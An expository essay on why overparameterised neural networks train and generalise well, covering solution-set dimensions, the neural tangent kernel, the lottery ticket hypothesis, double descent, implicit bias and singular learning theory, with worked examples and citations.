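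With b outputs, each example gives b equations, and the dimension becomes p − bN. Suppose a smooth network with 1.5 million parameters is trained to produce ten prescribed numbers for each of 60,000 photographs. There are 600,000 equations, so the exact solutions, if there are any, normally form a set with 900,000 dimensions. Each additional parameter adds one more dimension. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), a paper on sampling minima, uses the same count to argue that overparameterised networks have at least p − N local directions in which the loss stays constant.

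Counting equations doesn't show that a solution exists, so Cooper proved existence separately for networks with a smoothed version of ReLU and at least N neurons in the last hidden layer, using much the same argument as Livni and colleagues.

The formula doesn't cover the width-seven student from the first section, for which p − N is negative. The formula holds only generically, and labels from a four-neuron teacher are one of the exceptions. The student has many solutions because some of its neurons are redundant, so another million examples from the same teacher would not rule out any of them.

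Şimşek and colleagues proved that if the data cover the whole input space, and the activation function satisfies a technical condition, the flat pieces counted by T include every global minimum. All these minima compute the teacher's function. With only N examples, however, the solutions have to agree on those examples but can differ everywhere else, so the extra dimensions include different functions as well as different parameter settings that compute the same function.

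### A guarantee for gradient descent

A large solution set doesn't guarantee that training will reach it. Proofs of convergence often rely on convexity. A surface is convex if the straight line between any two of its points never passes below it, and on such a surface every local minimum is also a global minimum. But the loss surface of an overparameterised network isn't convex, even close to a solution.

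The smallest example is a network that computes awx and has to output 1 for the input 1. Its solutions form the curve aw = 1. Both (a, w) = (2, ½) and (½, 2) lie on it, but the point halfway between them gives an output of about 1.56. Even when two solutions are very close together, their midpoint is not a solution, because the curve bends everywhere. Liu, Zhu and Belkin (2020), in *Loss landscapes and optimization in over-parameterized non-linear systems and neural networks*, show that this is typical when parameters outnumber equations. *Fit without fear* (2021), a paper on the mathematics of deep learning, calls it one of the field's key lessons about optimisation.

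Liu and colleagues replace convexity with a condition on the slope: wherever the loss is still high, the gradient must be large. For squared error, this follows from a property of the Jacobian J. This matrix has one row per example and one column per parameter, and each entry is the rate at which an output changes with a parameter. Let e be the list of the N errors, so that L = ‖e‖²/N. Then

∇L = (2/N) Jᵀe

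‖∇L‖² = (4/N²) eᵀJJᵀe

Suppose the smallest eigenvalue of JJᵀ is at least μ > 0. Then eᵀJJᵀe ≥ μ‖e‖², and therefore

‖∇L‖² ≥ (4μ/N) L

The gradient can now be zero only if the loss is zero, so there are no saddles or bad local minima in any region where the condition holds. For gradient descent with very small steps, the loss falls at the rate ‖∇L‖², which gives exponential convergence:

dL/dt = −‖∇L‖² ≤ −(4μ/N) L, so L(t) ≤ L(0) e^(−4μt/N)

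A positive smallest eigenvalue means that the rows of J are linearly independent, so to first order, some small change to the parameters can correct the error on any one example without changing the other outputs. The rows cannot be linearly independent if there are fewer parameters than examples.

The condition only has to hold near the starting point, because the same inequality implies that the parameters travel a total distance of at most ‖e(0)‖/√μ, where e(0) is the list of initial errors. If the smallest eigenvalue stays above μ within that distance of the starting point, a global minimum exists there and training converges to one. Liu and colleagues give corresponding results for gradient descent with steps of finite size, and for the common variant that uses a random part of the data at each step.

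This is the first statement about basins, since it concerns the starting point and the whole path that follows. We still need to explain why a wide network should satisfy the condition.

### The neural tangent kernel

The matrix JJᵀ is called the neural tangent kernel. Its entry for examples k and l is ∇f(xₖ)·∇f(xₗ), which measures how much a training step on one example changes the output on the other. In a narrow network, this matrix can change a great deal during training, and its smallest eigenvalue may reach zero.

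In a very wide network, the kernel hardly changes during training. Liu and colleagues consider networks whose layers are scaled by one over the square root of their width and whose output layer has no activation function. Within a ball of fixed radius around a random initialization, the kernel changes by order 1/√m, where m is the width. Its smallest eigenvalue is generally positive at initialization, so it stays positive throughout training if the network is wide enough.

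In a wide network, many neurons contribute to the output, so each neuron's weights need to change only slightly for the combined output to change by the required amount. Over such small changes, the network is almost linear in its parameters, and training it is much like solving a system of linear equations with more unknowns than equations.

A simple count suggests that surplus parameters also help without extreme width. The settings where JJᵀ has a zero eigenvalue normally form a set with p − N + 1 fewer dimensions than the parameter space. More surplus parameters therefore make this set thinner and easier to miss. Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a random matrix in place of J. The ratio κ of the largest to the smallest eigenvalue, which governs how slow the slowest part of training is, then satisfies

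E[log κ] < 2 log(p / (p − N + 1)) + 5

With 10,000 examples, the right-hand side is about 23 when p = N and about 6 when p = 2N. These values are on a logarithmic scale, so the improvement in κ is a factor of many millions if the bound is even roughly tight. The Jacobian of a real network isn't a random matrix, so this calculation is only an illustration.

### Where real networks depart from the theory

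The strongest guarantees apply to networks that nobody uses. Cooper (2020), in *The critical locus of overparameterized neural networks*, distinguishes three levels of overparameterisation:

| Level | Width compared with N examples | What theorists can prove |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | About √N, so that p is of the same order as N | The dimension of the solution set |
| Very wide | More than N neurons in every hidden layer | No local minimum is isolated |
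| Extremely wide | A power of N | Gradient descent from a random start converges to a global minimum with high probability |

Practical networks belong to the first level. For a training set of 60,000 photographs, the second level would require more than 60,000 neurons in each hidden layer, and the third could require far more.

At realistic widths, the convergence theorems don't cover some critical points. Cooper describes one family of these points in networks with at least three hidden layers, where several weight matrices are entirely zero. The loss there has positive curvature in one direction and none in any other. Theorems about escaping from saddles require a direction of negative curvature, so they don't apply. Cooper shows that no theorem available at the time ruled out training ending at such a point, but doesn't show that it ever does.

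The dimensions of these sets are somewhat reassuring. In a network with three hidden layers of width m, the set of global minima has a dimension of about 2m² for large m and fixed data. A larger family of critical points, which contains the one just described, has a dimension of only about m². An exact fit requires the parameters to satisfy bN conditions, however wide the network is, whereas the number of conditions for belonging to that family grows like m². Comparing dimensions is closer to comparing volumes than counting pieces is, but this comparison covers only the critical points that Cooper identified.

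Very large models have billions of parameters or more, but they also learn from enormous datasets, so the number of equations may be comparable to the number of parameters. Liu and colleagues call such systems "almost over-parameterized". An exact fit may not exist, and local minima may fill the region of low loss. They propose that the slope condition still holds above some level of loss, and that training usually stops before the loss falls below that level. They prove approximate convergence under this assumption, but only conjecture that real systems satisfy it.

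The guarantee doesn't require the kernel to stay constant. Putting an activation function on the output, or connecting two wide networks through a narrow layer, can make the kernel vary considerably, but Liu and colleagues show that its smallest eigenvalue can remain positive in both cases. Their proof relies on a near-constant kernel, a tool they describe as powerful but "somewhat crude". It may not explain much about why networks of ordinary width train well.

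### Low-loss paths between trained networks

Some evidence about the solution set comes from practical networks. Two networks of the same shape, trained on the same data from different random starting weights, normally end with different weights. Averaging these weights usually gives a network that performs poorly. One reason is that the two networks may have similar neurons in different positions, so the average mixes unrelated neurons.

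Cooper reports, however, that several groups had found curved paths between such networks along which the loss often doesn't increase much. This property is called mode connectivity. Martinelli and colleagues (2026) cite work by Draxler and colleagues (2018), who found only negligible barriers between low-loss minima in large networks. So ordinary image classifiers have a similar, though usually approximate, form of the connectedness that Şimşek and colleagues proved for students of a teacher.

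Most proofs that the set of global minima is exactly connected for finite data need strong assumptions, such as layers wider than the number of examples. At realistic widths, Cooper's theorem allows the set to have several separate parts. A low-loss path between two solutions also doesn't imply that training is easy, because it shows that two successful runs ended in the same valley but gives no information about initialisations that led elsewhere.

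Şimşek and colleagues mention a proof by Kuditipudi and colleagues (2019) that relies on redundancy directly. It concerns ReLU networks that can lose half their neurons without a significant increase in loss, and it joins any two of them by a path of straight segments along which the loss stays low. A two-layer network shows why spare neurons help. Suppose network A needs only the first half of its neurons. The other half can take on the incoming weights of the neurons that network B needs, with their outgoing weights still at zero. Then reduce A's outgoing weights and raise B's in proportion, so that the output is

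(1 − t)f_A(x) + t f_B(x), with t going from 0 to 1

The errors mix in the same proportion. For squared error, the loss along this segment therefore never exceeds the larger of the losses at A and B, and if both networks fit the data exactly, it stays at zero. The function can still change, because the network halfway between A and B computes the average of two functions that agree on every training example but may disagree on any other input.

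## Whether wide networks succeed because they contain lucky small ones

One popular explanation that doesn't involve saddle points is that a wide network succeeds because it probably contains a small one whose random starting weights happen to suit the task, and training finds it. The idea grew out of work on pruning. Engineers had long known that they could delete most of a trained network's weights with little loss of accuracy. But when they reset the remaining small network to new random weights and trained it again, it usually did worse than the original.

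### The pruning experiment

Frankle and Carbin (2018), in *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, found starting weights from which these small networks do train well. Their procedure has five steps:

1. Give a network random starting weights and record them.
2. Train the network.
3. Prune it by fixing the smallest weights at zero.
4. Rewind each surviving weight to its recorded starting value.
5. Train the surviving subnetwork by itself.

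They usually repeated the cycle, pruning 20% of the remaining weights each time, which leaves about 21% after seven rounds. One of their networks had 266,000 weights, more than four for each training image in MNIST. The rewound subnetwork with 21% of those weights reached its lowest error on held-out images 38% sooner than the full network. Subnetworks stayed at least as accurate as the full network until only about 3.6% of the weights remained.

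Frankle and Carbin called these subnetworks winning tickets. As a control, they kept the surviving connections but drew new random starting weights. At 21% of the original size, the winning ticket learned 2.5 times as fast as this control and was half a percentage point more accurate. The pattern of connections alone therefore did not explain the winning ticket's success.

Their lottery ticket hypothesis, which generalises this result, is that a large network with random weights contains a much smaller subnetwork that can match the full network's test accuracy in no more training steps when trained alone from the same starting weights.

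The result was less clear in deeper networks. In VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, the procedure found winning tickets at the usual step size only if training began with smaller steps. Frankle and Carbin also confirmed another group's finding that VGG-19 can lose up to 80% of its weights and still train well when the rest are reset to new random values. The original starting values mattered only after heavier pruning.

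### From the finding to a conjecture

Frankle and Carbin also offered an "untested conjecture" that large networks train easily because training "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights", and because a larger network has more subnetworks that might be winning tickets. The pruning experiment can't establish whether a ticket caused the full network's success, because it identifies the ticket only after that network has trained successfully.

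Martinelli and colleagues (2026) accept the hypothesis but reject the conjecture. They collected more than 30 statements from papers, blogs and lecture slides that use the lottery to explain why large networks succeed, and some present the conjecture as established.

Taken literally, the conjecture makes training a parallel search, in which every subnetwork attempts the task at once and the full network succeeds if any of them does. This picture rests on two assumptions. One is sufficiency: a network that contains a winning ticket always succeeds. The other is independence: whether one subnetwork would succeed has no bearing on whether another would. If a network of minimal width fails with probability p₀, and a wider network contains n subnetworks of that size, then

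P(failure) ≤ p₀ⁿ

The number n grows quickly with width. If the minimal width is four, a network of width five contains 5 four-neuron subnetworks, one of width six contains 15, and one of width seven contains 35. If half of all runs fail at width four, at most 1 in 32 should fail at width five, and about 3 in 100 billion at width seven. Counting subsets of connections instead of whole neurons gives even more candidates, with 455 at width five for a network with two inputs and one output.

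### Testing sufficiency and scaling

Martinelli and colleagues used the four-neuron ReLU teacher from the first section to test whether containing a winning ticket is enough for a wider network to reach a global minimum. Their winning tickets were the starting weights of the 7 students, out of 100, that had reached one. The team put each ticket into a five-neuron student, gave the extra neuron random weights, and trained the result, repeating this with 30 random draws per ticket. Only about 65% of these runs reached a global minimum, so one extra neuron often spoiled a start that had worked without it.

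This can happen because each neuron's gradient depends on the errors, and the errors depend on the output of the whole network, so the fifth neuron affects how the other four train from the first step. For the loss to reach zero, the fifth neuron must also end up adding no error, for example by contributing nothing or by sharing another neuron's role.

The team then took winning tickets from one of Frankle and Carbin's CIFAR-10 networks and restored some of the pruned connections. They chose the new weights to reverse the direction of the ticket's first gradient as nearly as possible, then trained the network normally. Accuracy fell at nearly all levels of pruning but rose for the most heavily pruned tickets, perhaps because the added capacity outweighed the bad start.

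When the team gave the restored connections ordinary random weights, however, the tickets did as well as before or slightly better. Martinelli and colleagues reply that one counterexample is enough to refute sufficiency as a general rule. They are right, but real networks start from random weights, not adversarial ones. The 65% result is therefore stronger evidence about ordinary training than the CIFAR-10 attack, although it comes from a tiny network.

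To test how failure depends on width, they used another four-neuron teacher and trained 4,000 students at each width from four to seven. Wider students failed less often, but the failure rate fell far more slowly than p₀ⁿ. One reason is that the subnetworks overlap. In a five-neuron network, any two four-neuron subnetworks share three neurons, so their outcomes can't be independent.

This result rules out the literal lottery, in which sufficiency and independence both hold. Frankle and Carbin never wrote down the formula p₀ⁿ. They made the looser suggestion that extra candidates help to some degree, which is harder to refute.

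### Milder ways of counting

Martinelli and colleagues also worked out two less extreme versions of the lottery. In one, only subnetworks with no neurons in common count as separate tickets, so a network of width m has about m/4 of them. In the other, each neuron independently has some chance of learning a feature the task requires, and the network succeeds if at least four do. The table applies each rule to a task on which half of all runs fail at width four.

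| Counting rule | Predicted failures at width 5 | Width 6 | Width 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every set of four neurons is a ticket | 3% | 0.003% | 0.000000003% |
| Only separate sets of four neurons are tickets | 42% | 35% | 30% |
| Each neuron succeeds or fails independently | 18% | 6% | 1.5% |

The measured failure rates lay between the predictions of the two milder rules. This is consistent with some kind of lottery, but four widths are too few to establish its form. Both rules still assume sufficiency, which the 65% result contradicts.

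On some tasks, having more neurons at the start helps fairly directly. *Tilting the Odds at the Lottery* (2024) describes a task where the data form four clusters, one in each quadrant of a plane. Four neurons are enough to solve it, but a random start may leave a quadrant without a neuron, and training may then miss the best solution. If each neuron is equally likely to start in any quadrant, four neurons cover all four quadrants about 9% of the time, and ten neurons about 78% of the time. Extra width helps here by making full coverage more likely, but the benefit grows much more slowly than the number of subnetworks.

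*Feature Purification* (2020) proves a related theorem for a network that learns d features. With only slightly more than d neurons, each feature has at least one neuron whose random initial weights favour that feature strongly enough for training to develop it.

### Races between neurons

Other researchers have studied how a lucky start turns into a large role in the trained network. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen (2022) treated ReLU neurons as gates that let some examples through and block others. While a neuron lets through the same examples, it acts as a linear function on them, which makes its training much easier to analyse. *It's not a Lottery, it's a Race* (Pinson, 2026) uses the same idea to follow individual neurons in networks with one hidden layer.

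In this account, the examples that a neuron lets through determine a target direction for its incoming weights. Let δ be the angle between the neuron's current direction and this target, and let s be the length of its incoming weight vector multiplied by the length of its outgoing one. Early in training, before the loss has dropped much, s grows roughly as

s(t) ∝ e^(c·cos(δ)·t)

The constant c depends on the learning rate and the examples. If two neurons share a target and have cosines of 0.9 and 0.6, their ratio grows by a factor of e^(0.3ct), which is about 20 when ct = 10. As the leading neuron starts to reduce the errors on its part of the task, the gradients that would let the slower neurons catch up also shrink.

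Pinson tested this on a two-class version of CIFAR-10 with 250 hidden neurons and 200 images. When the starting weights were very small, the neurons' angles at the start largely predicted which neurons would end up with the largest weights. After training, Pinson could merge nearly parallel neurons until 150 remained, and the loss rose by only 0.1%. With more typical starting weights, early angles still predicted the final size of the weights fairly well, but merging neurons affected the loss.

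The race account supports the idea that a neuron's starting direction can matter a great deal. But it doesn't support parallel search, because each neuron's progress depends on how much of the error the others have already removed. It also describes competition between single neurons, not between the sets of connections that Frankle and Carbin call tickets. The prediction is imperfect even in this simple setting, since some groups of neurons start growing late, and target directions can change once the loss falls.

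### Subnetworks that work without training

The strong lottery ticket hypothesis goes further than the original by claiming that a sufficiently large random network contains a subnetwork that already performs well, so pruning alone could replace training. Malach and colleagues proved a form of it in 2020. *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum* (2020) gives a much smaller bound on the size required, with the random network larger than the target network by only a logarithmic factor.

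The proof approximates each weight of the target network with a sum of random weights. Twenty random numbers have more than a million subsets, so some subset will normally have a sum very close to any desired value within a suitable range. Each extra number doubles the number of subsets, so a logarithmic number of spare weights is enough. *The Strong Lottery Ticket Hypothesis for Multi-Head Attention Mechanisms* (2025) studies the same question for attention, a central component of modern language models.

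Researchers have also found such subnetworks in experiments. *The Propensity for Density in Feed-forward Models* (Schoots, Jackson and colleagues, 2024) describes how Ramanujan and colleagues searched untrained networks for subnetworks that could classify CIFAR-10 images. The best ones reached decent accuracy with about half of the weights.

These results show that useful subnetworks exist, but they do not explain ordinary training. Gradient descent changes the weights, whereas finding a strong ticket means choosing which random weights to keep and leaving their values unchanged. That choice is NP-hard, and practical methods for making it rely on another large optimisation.

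A newer theorem does cover training. In *A universal compression theory for lottery ticket hypothesis and neural scaling laws*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) prove that a very wide network can shrink to a width that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the original width, while its learning dynamics stay almost the same. This supports the hypothesis that small trainable networks exist, but not the conjecture, because the small network reproduces the training of the entire large one and isn't the winner among many candidates.

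### Whether the small network is there from the start

A winning ticket at the start of training is a set of weights that can learn the task, and it need not yet compute anything useful. Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in winning tickets move further during training than other weights do, so these tickets do not start close to a finished solution. This weakens the hope of explaining a large network by finding and reading a small one that already worked at the start. In an online discussion titled *updating the lottery ticket hypothesis*, John Wentworth doubts that ready-made circuits are common, because there are so many possible functions, such as responding to dogs, that no realistic network could start with a neuron for most of them.

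Studies of small networks whose solutions are known suggest that the starting weights can still contain a rough version of the final solution. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) analyses networks that learn to add numbers as on a clock face. Each neuron starts with a mixture of periodic patterns of different frequencies, and its random starting weights determine which frequency eventually dominates. *Toy Combinatorial Interpretability Models Reveal Lottery Tickets in Early Feature Space* (2026) studies networks that learn a simple logical rule. The winning tickets there are places in the network where the starting weights are already close to the patterns that will later represent the relevant features, but the full network must be trained to find out which places matter.

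Larger networks may not contain a usable ticket at initialisation. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, Frankle, Dziugaite and colleagues (2019) pruned ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, and reset the remaining weights to their starting values. The subnetwork reached 73.7% accuracy, 2.4 points below the full network and barely above the 73.1% of a randomly pruned one. When they instead reset the weights to their values from early in training, the subnetworks matched the full network's accuracy.

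"Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis" traced the difference between subnetworks that match the full network and those that don't to how strongly the order of the training examples affects the outcome. The experiments trained two copies of a network from the same weights but with the examples in different orders, then checked whether the error rose along the straight line between the two sets of trained weights. If it didn't rise, the network was considered stable. Heavily pruned subnetworks matched the full network only when they were stable. The unpruned ResNet-50 became stable about 20% of the way through training, so the full network's early training had added something that its random starting weights lacked.

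A small network might still emerge by the end of training, and Schoots and colleagues looked for one. They trained fully connected networks on MNIST, the widest 50 times as wide as the narrowest, and then removed the smallest weights until accuracy fell by 5%. They did not retrain the networks during pruning, because they wanted to measure the solution that training had found. The widest network needed 32% of its weights, whereas it would have needed only 6% if every network had relied on a core the same size as the one in their standard network.

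In absolute terms, the core grew from about 17,000 weights in the narrowest network to about 620,000 in the widest. Some of this growth could be redundancy, since pruning may keep several neurons that share one role. But the narrowest network reached the same training loss with only 24,000 weights in total, so training the widest network did not produce the small solution it could have represented.

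Retraining a winning ticket produces a separate, much smaller network with its own training history. Martinelli and colleagues cite evidence that tickets end up computing functions similar to those of the full networks they came from. But similar outputs alone can't establish that both networks use the same mechanism, and an explanation of how the ticket works applies to the full network only if they do.

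## Which solutions training picks, and whether larger networks learn simpler functions

The wide networks that Schoots and colleagues pruned relied on far more weights than their task required. But a network can use many weights to compute a simple function, so their result doesn't show how the function changes as a network grows. Zero-loss solutions can give different outputs on new inputs, so a trained network's predictions on those inputs depend on which solution training reaches.

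### Networks that can memorise random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, showed how bad some of these solutions are. They replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random class and trained standard image classifiers without changing the training settings. The table compares two of their networks, both trained without data augmentation (random changes to the images) or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

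| Network | Parameters | Labels | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | true | 100% | 85.75% |
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | random | 100% | 9.78% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | true | 100% | 52.39% |
| Fully connected, three hidden layers | 1.74 million | random | 100% | 10.48% |

A random guess among ten classes is right 10% of the time. Random labels slowed training only by a small constant factor. On ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger network fit 95.2% of the random labels.

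Each network can therefore represent functions that fit the training images perfectly and are useless on new ones. With true labels, training finds a much better function. Augmentation and weight decay can't be the main reason, because turning both on raised Inception's test accuracy only from 86% to 89%. The number of parameters doesn't explain it either. The fully connected network has slightly more parameters than Inception and also fits every true label, but it is 33 percentage points less accurate on new images.

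### Double descent

According to classical statistics, enlarging a model first lowers test error, because the model can capture more of the pattern, and then raises it, because the model starts to fit noise. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) recounts experiments by Belkin and colleagues (2019) in which the test error of neural networks and several other kinds of model fell, rose to a peak near the interpolation threshold, and then fell again as the models kept growing.

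Nakkiran and colleagues (2019) found double descent in more realistic networks, including image classifiers and translation models. The peak was large when they gave 10–20% of the training examples wrong labels, and small or absent without this added noise. Double descent also appeared when they fixed the network's size and trained it for longer. In one setting, training on four and a half times as much data made the test loss worse, because the larger dataset had moved the interpolation threshold up to the size of the model.

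Some of the early evidence was weaker than it looked. Belkin and colleagues started each neural network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but started those above it from random weights. When they used random weights throughout, accuracy at the peak was about 85% instead of 80%, and the peak was much harder to see. With decision trees, they enlarged a single tree up to the threshold and then averaged several trees, which reduces error anyway. Ending training once held-out error stops improving can also remove the peak.

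### A regression with more weights than examples

Linear regression is simple enough to show where the second descent can come from. Suppose a model computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and has one training example, with inputs (1, 2) and output 5. Every solution lies on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. The gradient of the squared error is

2(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5) · (1, 2)

so each step of gradient descent moves the weights in the direction (1, 2) or its opposite. From (0, 0), the weights can only reach the solution (1, 2). Any other solution has the form (1, 2) + t(2, −1), and its squared length is 5 + 5t². Gradient descent has found the solution with the smallest norm, although nothing in the loss asks for small weights.

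The same argument works for any number of examples. If the weights start at zero, they remain a linear combination of the input vectors xₖ. Any other exact solution differs from the one gradient descent finds by a vector v with v·xₖ = 0 for every example. So v is perpendicular to the solution found, and adding it increases the length of the weight vector.

If the model has a third input, which equals 2 in the training example, gradient descent finds (5/9)(1, 2, 2), and the norm falls from 2.24 to 1.67. An extra weight can never raise the minimum norm, because setting that weight to zero recovers the old solution. It can lower the norm because the output can be split among more weights.

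A second example shows why models generalise poorly at the interpolation threshold. Suppose the true function is x₁ + x₂. The training inputs are (1, 1) and (1, 1.1), but the recorded outputs contain small errors, 2.1 instead of 2 and 2.0 instead of 2.1. The next table shows the results with two weights and with two versions of a third input.

| Model | Weights found from zero | Norm | Prediction when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0 (truth: 1) |
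|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs | (3.1, −1) | 3.26 | 3.1 |
| Third input unrelated to the target, 1 and −1 in the two examples | (0.98, 1.02, 0.10) | 1.42 | 1.08 or 0.88, if the third input is 1 or −1 |
| Third input a copy of the first | (1.55, −1, 1.55) | 2.41 | 3.1 |

With two weights and two examples, only one exact fit exists, and label errors of 0.1 make its weights huge. Adding the unrelated third input allows more than one exact fit. Gradient descent finds one in which the third input's small weight fits most of the label errors and the other two weights are close to their true values. Sterkenburg and colleagues describe a general version of this split from Bartlett and colleagues (2021), who write such solutions as a simple part that predicts well plus a "spiky" part that fits the noise.

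Copying an input also lowers the norm but leaves every prediction the same, so a smaller norm doesn't guarantee a simpler function when the number of weights has changed.

Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that nothing about these phenomena is special to neural networks. He reproduces double descent in a linear model with random features, and uses polynomials to show how a very flexible model can fit noise and still predict well. The polynomial loss includes a penalty

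Σⱼ γʲwⱼ², with γ > 1

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. The penalty grows with j, so the polynomial uses high powers only where the data require them. Wilson calls such a preference a soft inductive bias, because it ranks solutions without excluding any. On three regression problems, a polynomial of degree 15 with this penalty did at least as well as plain polynomials of degree 2 and degree 15 at every dataset size. A version of degree 150 could fit pure noise perfectly and still described structured data reasonably well.

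### The optimiser's own preference

In the regression, the preference for small weights comes from gradient descent and its starting point. Researchers call this kind of preference an implicit bias because nobody added it to the loss. Zhang and colleagues proposed implicit bias as a partial explanation for their results. Belkin suggested that, in general, good training methods select the smoothest function that fits the data.

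Some neural networks do behave this way. *The Geometric Occam's Razor Implicit in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a ReLU network with three layers of 300 units, trained on only 10 points without explicit regularisation. The learned curve was close in length to the shortest path through the points, although the network could have produced a curve with thousands of straight pieces. Chen, Gamst and Walker (2016), in *The empirical size of trained neural networks*, report a related effect in ReLU networks with one input. With K layers of n neurons, the function can have on the order of nᴷ straight pieces, but ordinary initialisation and training give only on the order of nK. For three layers of 300 neurons, nᴷ is 27 million and nK is 900.

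A bias towards simple functions can prevent a network from fitting its training data exactly. *Simplicity bias and optimization threshold in two-layer ReLU networks* (2024) proves this for data from a linear model with noise. If the network starts from small weights and the number of examples exceeds a certain threshold, training converges to the ordinary least-squares line, even when the network has far more neurons than examples. A better fit to the training data exists, so surplus width does not always lead to a global minimum, but the line is the best predictor for new data.

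The minimum-norm proof doesn't directly apply to neural networks. A network whose weights all start at zero has a gradient of zero in its hidden layers, so training has to start from random weights. In the very wide networks from the convergence theorems, training is almost linear and ends close to the solution nearest its starting point. But Zhao warns that a theorem about such networks may explain convergence without explaining how networks learn features.

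Louis (2025), in *Inductive bias and feature-learning, two challenges understanding DNNs*, doubts that the optimiser matters most. Training on small random batches can improve accuracy by up to about 5 percentage points over training on large ones, but adjusting the step size can remove this difference. The gap between the Inception and fully connected networks is much larger, although Zhang and colleagues trained them in much the same way.

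### The share of parameter space taken up by simple functions

Louis proposes instead that most parameter settings compute simple functions before any training. Consider one neuron with two on/off inputs that outputs "yes" when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is positive and "no" otherwise. There are 16 possible yes/no functions of two on/off inputs, so picking one at random would give "always no" one time in 16. But if each weight is equally likely to be positive or negative, both are negative a quarter of the time, and the neuron then always outputs "no".

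Louis reports experiments and calculations in which the probability that random parameters produce a given function drops roughly exponentially as the function's Kolmogorov complexity increases. Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that computes the function. Nobody can compute this length exactly, so experiments use approximations.

If training picked at random from all parameter settings that fit the data S, the probability of ending at a function f that fits would be

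P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

where P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit. The data rule out the functions that don't fit, and the preference for simple functions among the rest carries over from the untrained network.

In linear regression, this account and the optimiser's bias coincide. Gradient descent from a random start changes only the part of the weights that affects the training outputs. If the starting weights follow a normal distribution centred on zero, the final weights follow that same distribution restricted to weights that fit the training data exactly. Training therefore samples from P(f | S).

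For neural networks, the match can only be approximate. Louis cites an error bound that assumes random sampling and depends only on P(S). It gave fairly tight predictions for networks trained by ordinary optimisers on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, and predicted higher errors when more labels were random. These results would be surprising if most of the bias came from the optimiser. Joar Skalse, who has worked on this account and defends it in *My Criticism of Singular Learning Theory*, adds that changing the architecture usually affects predictions on new data much more than changing the optimiser does.

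The preference for simple functions doesn't hold for every network. In deep networks with tanh activations and large starting weights, it weakens as layers are added. In infinitely wide ReLU networks, theorists have proved that one form of the preference gets stronger with depth.

Increasing the width seems to matter less. Infinitely wide networks that sample from P(f | S) generalise about as well as trained networks of ordinary width. Louis takes this to suggest that the explanation for generalisation shouldn't depend much on size. This account explains why extra width does little harm, but it gives no strong reason to expect that widening an already wide network will make it learn simpler functions.

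### Singular learning theory

Singular learning theory also relies on volumes in parameter space, but it measures them around a particular solution. It is a branch of Bayesian statistics for models in which many parameter settings give the same function. Let V(ε) be the volume of settings near a solution whose loss is less than ε above the solution's own loss. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c·ε^λ

sometimes with an extra factor that is a power of log(1/ε). The exponent λ is the learning coefficient. If λ is small, the region of low loss shrinks slowly as the standard tightens, so a solution has many near-equivalents close by.

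The simplest case is a loss that rises quadratically in some directions and is flat in the others. Suppose the network has p parameters and p_free flat directions, and let uᵢ be the distance from the solution in the i-th curved direction. The excess loss is

Σᵢ aᵢuᵢ², with p − p_free terms and every aᵢ > 0

The settings with an excess loss below ε form an ellipsoid in the curved directions, whose half-width in direction i is √(ε/aᵢ). In the flat directions, the size of the region doesn't depend on ε. Multiplying the widths gives a volume proportional to √ε once for each curved direction, so

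V(ε) ∝ ε^((p − p_free)/2) and λ = (p − p_free)/2

The width-four student from the earlier sections has 12 weights if it has two inputs, one output and no biases. At an isolated global minimum with no flat directions, its learning coefficient λ is 6. A width-five student has 15 weights, but if one neuron is unused, its two incoming weights are free and λ is (15 − 2)/2 = 6.5. The extra neuron adds three weights but only 0.5 to λ, so 2λ is a kind of effective parameter count. Halving the number of non-flat directions gives the wrong λ when the loss isn't quadratic in those directions. For a single parameter with loss u⁴, the low-loss interval has length 2ε^(1/4), so λ is ¼ even though there is no flat direction.

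In Bayesian learning, settings with an excess loss much above 1/N lose almost all their probability after N examples. If solutions fit equally well, the probability near each one is then roughly proportional to V(1/N), or N^(−λ), so solutions with more redundancy, and hence a lower λ, are more probable. With 10,000 examples, a solution with λ = 6.5 has about 10,000 times the probability of one with λ = 7.5, apart from constant factors.

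Skalse objects that this doesn't explain why neural networks predict well, because a function with a low learning coefficient need not be simple. His example is a 15-parameter machine that learns polynomials of degree four. The constant term is a single parameter, the coefficient of x is a product of two, and so on up to a product of five for x⁴. According to Skalse, the redundancy in the longer products makes x⁴ a more probable fit than simpler functions such as x².

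The quadratic formula doesn't support this ranking. Measured over all inputs, x² and x⁴ each fix five coefficients, and at a typical setting each condition removes one free direction. That leaves ten free parameters in both cases, so λ is 5/2 for both. But a counterexample is easy to build. Suppose a model draws lines with slope 1 − θ³. Near θ = 0, where the slope is one, the loss grows like θ⁶, so this parameter adds only ⅙ to λ. Near θ = 1, where the line is flat, it adds ½. The lower λ favours the sloping line over the flat one only because of how the formula is written.

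Daniel Murfet, who works on the theory, replied under Skalse's post. He wasn't sure which polynomial had the lower coefficient but agreed that such machines exist. In his view, λ measures how costly it is to refine an almost correct solution within a given model, which differs from how short a program for the function would be. He separated two questions. Singular learning theory comes close to explaining how an overparameterised model *can* predict well, but is far from explaining why neural networks in particular do so on natural data. It does reduce the harder question to a more specific one, through a formula for one Bayesian version of the error on new data:

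error ≈ L₀ + (λ + ν)/N

L₀ is roughly the loss of the solution, and ν is the singular fluctuation, a second quantity from the theory. We still have to explain why all three numbers are low for neural networks.

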